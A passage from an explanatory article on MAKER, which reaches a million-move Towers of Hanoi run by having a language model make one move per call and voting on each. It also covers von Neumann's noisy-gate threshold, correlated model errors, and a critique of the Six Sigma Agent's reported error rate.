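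Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and tested whether random sampling caused the collapse. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% under ordinary sampling. The model's most likely answer was therefore wrong, which matters for voting because a vote selects the most common answer.

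The two sides measured different abilities. Models that can write a program to solve the puzzle often can't carry out the same procedure for hundreds of moves in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues found the same weakness in a running-sum task, which requires no planning.

### One move per call

MAKER has the model make one move per call. Each call contains the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a procedure: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and ordinary code copies the position into the next call. No call contains the earlier conversation, so the context doesn't grow or include the model's old mistakes.

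*LEAD* (2026), a paper on recovery in long reasoning tasks, uses the same arrangement as a baseline and calls it atomic decomposition. This arrangement makes a mistake very hard to repair, because when a call receives a position that is legal but wrong, nothing in the prompt shows that an earlier move was a mistake.

Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rate per move on 10,000 randomly chosen steps. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that does not reason before answering, was wrong 0.22% of the time. The rate hardly changed with the number of disks, unlike in Apple's test. Without voting, a model with that error rate would solve 57% of eight-disk puzzles and 11% of ten-disk ones. Asking for one move per call therefore helps a lot even without voting. The comparison with Apple's models is loose, though, because GPT-4.1 mini wrote about 540 tokens for each move, more than 50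 times as many as a bare list of moves requires, so it had much more room to work out each one.

### How the vote works

MAKER samples answers to a step until one of them leads every other by a vote margin of m (the paper writes it k). The formula for the result has a short derivation if there is only one possible wrong answer, which each sample gives with probability 1 − p.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + m right ones, and its probability is p^(w+m) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer wins the new sequence, whose probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+m). The second probability is ((1 − p)/p)^m times the first, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the same ratio holds between the total chance of a wrong result and the total chance of a right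 one. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

The run succeeds if all n steps do, so its success rate is the vote's accuracy on one step raised to the power n. MAKER thus keeps the multiplicative model but replaces the accuracy of a single answer with the vote's much higher accuracy. The table gives the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves.

| Vote margin m | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9978 (GPT-4.1 mini) |
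|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.6% |
| 3 | practically 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 4 | practically 0 | 99% | above 99.9% |
| 6 | 14% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

When errors are rare, the chance that the run fails is about n × ((1 − p)/p)^m. To keep it below a small number δ, the margin must be at least

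m = ln(n/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

The required vote margin grows with the logarithm of n, the number of steps, because each extra vote in the margin divides the error rate by the same factor. At p = 0.99 the factor is 99, so raising the margin by one allows a task 99 times as long with the same chance of success. For a 90% chance of success, a thousand steps require a margin of 2, a million require 4 and a billion require 5.

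Each step takes about m/(2p − 1) samples, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. Meyerson and colleagues used this to project the cost of a 20-disk run with a 95% chance of success for several 2025 models.

| Model | Errors per move | Margin needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
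| Kimi K2 | 3.9% | 6 | $22,900 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.7% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |

In theory, even GPT-4.1 nano could finish the run with about 100 samples per move, although it gets more than a third of moves wrong. This holds only if its errors are independent.

Voting works much better on single moves than on long answers. If one call made 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy each, only about one call in 23,000 would get every move right, and the correct answer would need several such calls to win a vote. With one move per call, 99 calls in 100 would give the right answer.

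### The run

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini with a margin of 3. They took the first sample of each step at temperature zero and the others at 0.1. MAKER discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asked again, because such replies often came from confused reasoning. In one example, the model overlooked the smallest disk, concluded that three moves were legal instead of one, and kept contradicting itself until it reached the token limit. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

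The system made every move correctly. As the formula predicts, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third vote, so nearly all the cost came from the first three samples of each step. The $3,500 in the table is a projection made before the run.

This single successful run is limited evidence of reliability. A system that accepted a wrong move once in 350,000 steps on average would still complete a run of this length one time in 20.

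The most revealing step was 10,241, which took 18 votes. The smallest disk was on the first peg, disk 13 was alone on the second, and disk 2 was on top of the third. The correct move was disk 2 onto disk 13. Many samples instead read the third peg's list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. These samples split into two groups that wrote the resulting position differently.

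With three candidates and a margin of 3, the right answer must have had between 8 and 10 of the 18 votes. If half of all samples at that step were right and a third gave the most common wrong answer, the right answer would win only about 77% of the time. That step alone may therefore have had a higher risk of failure than the roughly 1% the formula gave for the whole run.

A few lines of code could have removed the danger, because both wrong answers break the rule against placing a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER's format check rejected any position that did not list each of the 20 disks exactly once, but it did not check whether the move was legal, and both wrong positions passed. Where a program can check a step, the check takes less compute and is safer than a vote.

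A program could also have solved the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the puzzle to test how far a model's own steps can be extended.

### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

MAKER applies an idea that John von Neumann presented in lectures in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He showed that a machine can compute reliably for any length of time even if all its parts sometimes fail, as long as each part fails rarely enough.

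Suppose that three wires carry copies of the same signal, a 0 or a 1, and that each is wrong independently with probability x. A gate outputs whichever value is on most of its inputs. A perfect gate would be wrong when two or three wires are wrong, which has probability

3x²(1 − x) + x³ = 3x² − 2x³

Now let the gate itself flip its output with probability ε. The output is wrong if the wires mislead the gate and it does not flip, or if they don't mislead it and it flips. Adding the two cases gives

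f(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

Another gate of the same kind can take three such outputs, each from a separate copy of the circuit, and the construction can continue for many layers. The error rate goes from x to f(x), then to f(f(x)), and so on. With ε = 1% and a starting error of 10%, it falls to 3.7%, 1.4% and 1.06% over the next three layers and settles at 1.03%. With ε = 20% and the same starting error, it rises to 22%, 27% and 31% and approaches 50%, where the output is no better than a coin toss.

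The threshold between these two outcomes comes from the behaviour of f near one half. A signal that is wrong half the time stays that way, since f(1/2) = 1/2 for any ε. The slope of f at that point is 1.5 × (1 − 2ε). If the slope is above 1, a signal slightly better than a coin toss improves at each layer until it reaches a lower, stable error rate. If the slope is 1 or less, every signal decays into noise. The slope is above 1 when 1 − 2ε > 2/3, or

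ε < 1/6

| Gate error rate ε | Error rate after many layers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 1/6 or more | 50% |

Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved in 1991, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, that no design using three-input gates can exceed this threshold if each gate's output feeds only one other gate. Von Neumann's constructions tolerated an error rate of only about 1%, because the gates had to compute as well as correct errors.

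The error rate in the table never falls below ε, since the last gate can always fail. The theorem guarantees that errors stop accumulating, however long the computation. A reliable device can then recover the right answer with any desired probability by reading enough copies of the output.

MAKER counts votes with ordinary code, which is reliable at every step. This corresponds to ε = 0 in von Neumann's formula, where any error rate below one half shrinks towards zero. The model's error rate can therefore be much higher than 1/6. Claude Haiku 4.5, at 18.4% errors, would be over the threshold as a noisy gate, but a reliable counter can still use its votes. When there are several wrong answers, the right one doesn't need a majority, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer.

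### Errors that samples share

Both results assume that copies fail independently. Suppose one step in a million has a wrong answer that nearly every sample gives. Voting makes the mistake more certain, and whatever the margin, the chance of getting through MAKER's run is at most

(1 − 0.000001)^1,048,575 = 35%

If one step in 100,000 is like this, the limit is 0.003%.

Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues sampled 10,000 steps twice and found none that was wrong both times. They took this as a sign that errors were sufficiently independent, but the test was too small to rule out rare steps that the model always got wrong. If one step in 20,000 had been like this, the test would still have found none 61% of the time, and the full run would have contained about 52 of them.

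The run itself gave better evidence on whether errors are independent. If they were, the first two votes should both have been wrong at one or two of the million steps. This happened far more often when Meyerson and colleagues allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such replies reduced these double errors, which they consider more important than the small gain in average accuracy. They also suggest rewording the prompt between samples, which might have helped at step 10,241, where the layout of the lists made the same misreading likely in each sample.

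A correlation coefficient is one way to measure how much errors overlap. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports coefficients for a model with a 5% error rate per action. The last column converts each coefficient into the chance that a second sample is wrong when the first one is.

| How they drew the samples | Correlation between errors | Chance that a second sample is also wrong |
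|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.42 | 45% |
| Same model, varied temperature | 0.18 | 22% |
| Different model families | 0.08 | 13% |
| Independent errors, for comparison | 0 | 5% |

Different models may share more errors than this. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, wrong answers chosen at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Benchmark questions are harder than moving a disk, so the 60% figure can't be applied to MAKER, but the study suggests that mixing models removes only some of the shared errors.

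### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel and colleagues at Lyzr, which sells agent software, claim that voting can make business tasks almost error-free. Their system splits a job into small actions and takes five samples of each from a mixture of models. It groups answers with similar meanings, and a language model picks the best answer from the largest group. If that group has less than 60% of the samples, the system takes more, up to 13. They report 3.4 errors per million actions on financial documents, customer support and contracts, compared with 50,000 for GPT-4o mini alone.

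The figure of 3.4 errors per million is hard to believe as a measurement. Observing a rate that low would require millions of actions with known right answers, and 3.4 per million is also the exact rate that defines the Six Sigma standard in manufacturing. Matching that standard exactly in all three kinds of work suggests that the figure was calculated rather than measured.

The calculation fails on their own numbers. They give an upper bound on the error rate after a vote, where ρ is the correlation between errors:

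error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × (rate with independent errors) + ρ × (rate of a single sample)

For 13 samples that are each wrong 5% of the time, independent errors would give about 1 error per million. With the measured ρ of 0.08, the second term alone is 0.4%, so the bound allows 4,000 errors per million. That would still be a twelvefold improvement on a single sample. A job of 100 actions would succeed 67% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a single sample per action.

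Patel and colleagues conclude that the system tolerates a correlation of up to about 0.99 with 11 samples, but solving their formula for 3.4 errors per million gives a maximum correlation of 0.00005 with 13 samples. With 11 samples, no correlation meets that target, because even independent errors would give 5.8 per million.

Taking more samples only when the vote is close has another limit. With independent errors at a rate of 5%, at least four of the first five samples are wrong in 30 of every million actions. If those wrong samples give the same answer, the system accepts it without taking more samples, and these cases alone put the error rate above 3.4 per million.

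The votes also don't look like the result of independent errors. Patel and colleagues say that 11% of actions had a contested vote, such as a 3–2 split. If each of the five samples were independently wrong 5% of the time, two or more would be wrong in only 2.3% of actions. Some actions were presumably much harder than others or had no single right answer, such as routing a support ticket that could go to more than one queue. The grouping method may also have separated answers that meant the same thing.

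The vote counter in this design can make errors, which puts the design closer to von Neumann's noisy gates than to MAKER. It correctly groups "$5M" with "$5,000,000", but it may also group two invoice totals that differ by one digit because they look similar. A language model then has to choose between them, and its errors set a minimum for the error rate of the whole system.

### What agents' tasks may lack

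*Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's summary of the research, describes a future in which millions of small agents work across hospitals, factories and government. MAKER's puzzle is much easier to divide than most such work. The prompt gave the procedure, the number of moves was known in advance, and 20 numbers described everything the next call needed. An agent repairing a large program usually can't compress what it has learned into a few lines, and much of its work is finding out what the steps are.

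Meyerson and colleagues took a first step towards having agents split up tasks themselves, using multiplication as the test. Agents proposed ways to split a problem into two smaller ones, and other agents voted on the proposals and on the answers. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini got all its five-digit by five-digit products right and 95% of its six-digit ones. But multiplication has well-known methods for splitting it up, so the result is only weak evidence about tasks where the right division is unclear.

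Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. MAKER compares moves exactly, which works because each position has one correct move. Two correct programs or two good plans can differ in almost every word, so an exact comparison would count them as different answers. The good answers may then split the vote, and a common mistake can win.

When the error lies in an agent's plan, several samples from the same starting point would tend to agree on the same wrong action, just as a restarted agent would probably repeat the error. If an agent believes that renaming its own account is a sensible way to contact Alex Turner, asking it five times may produce five votes for renaming it.
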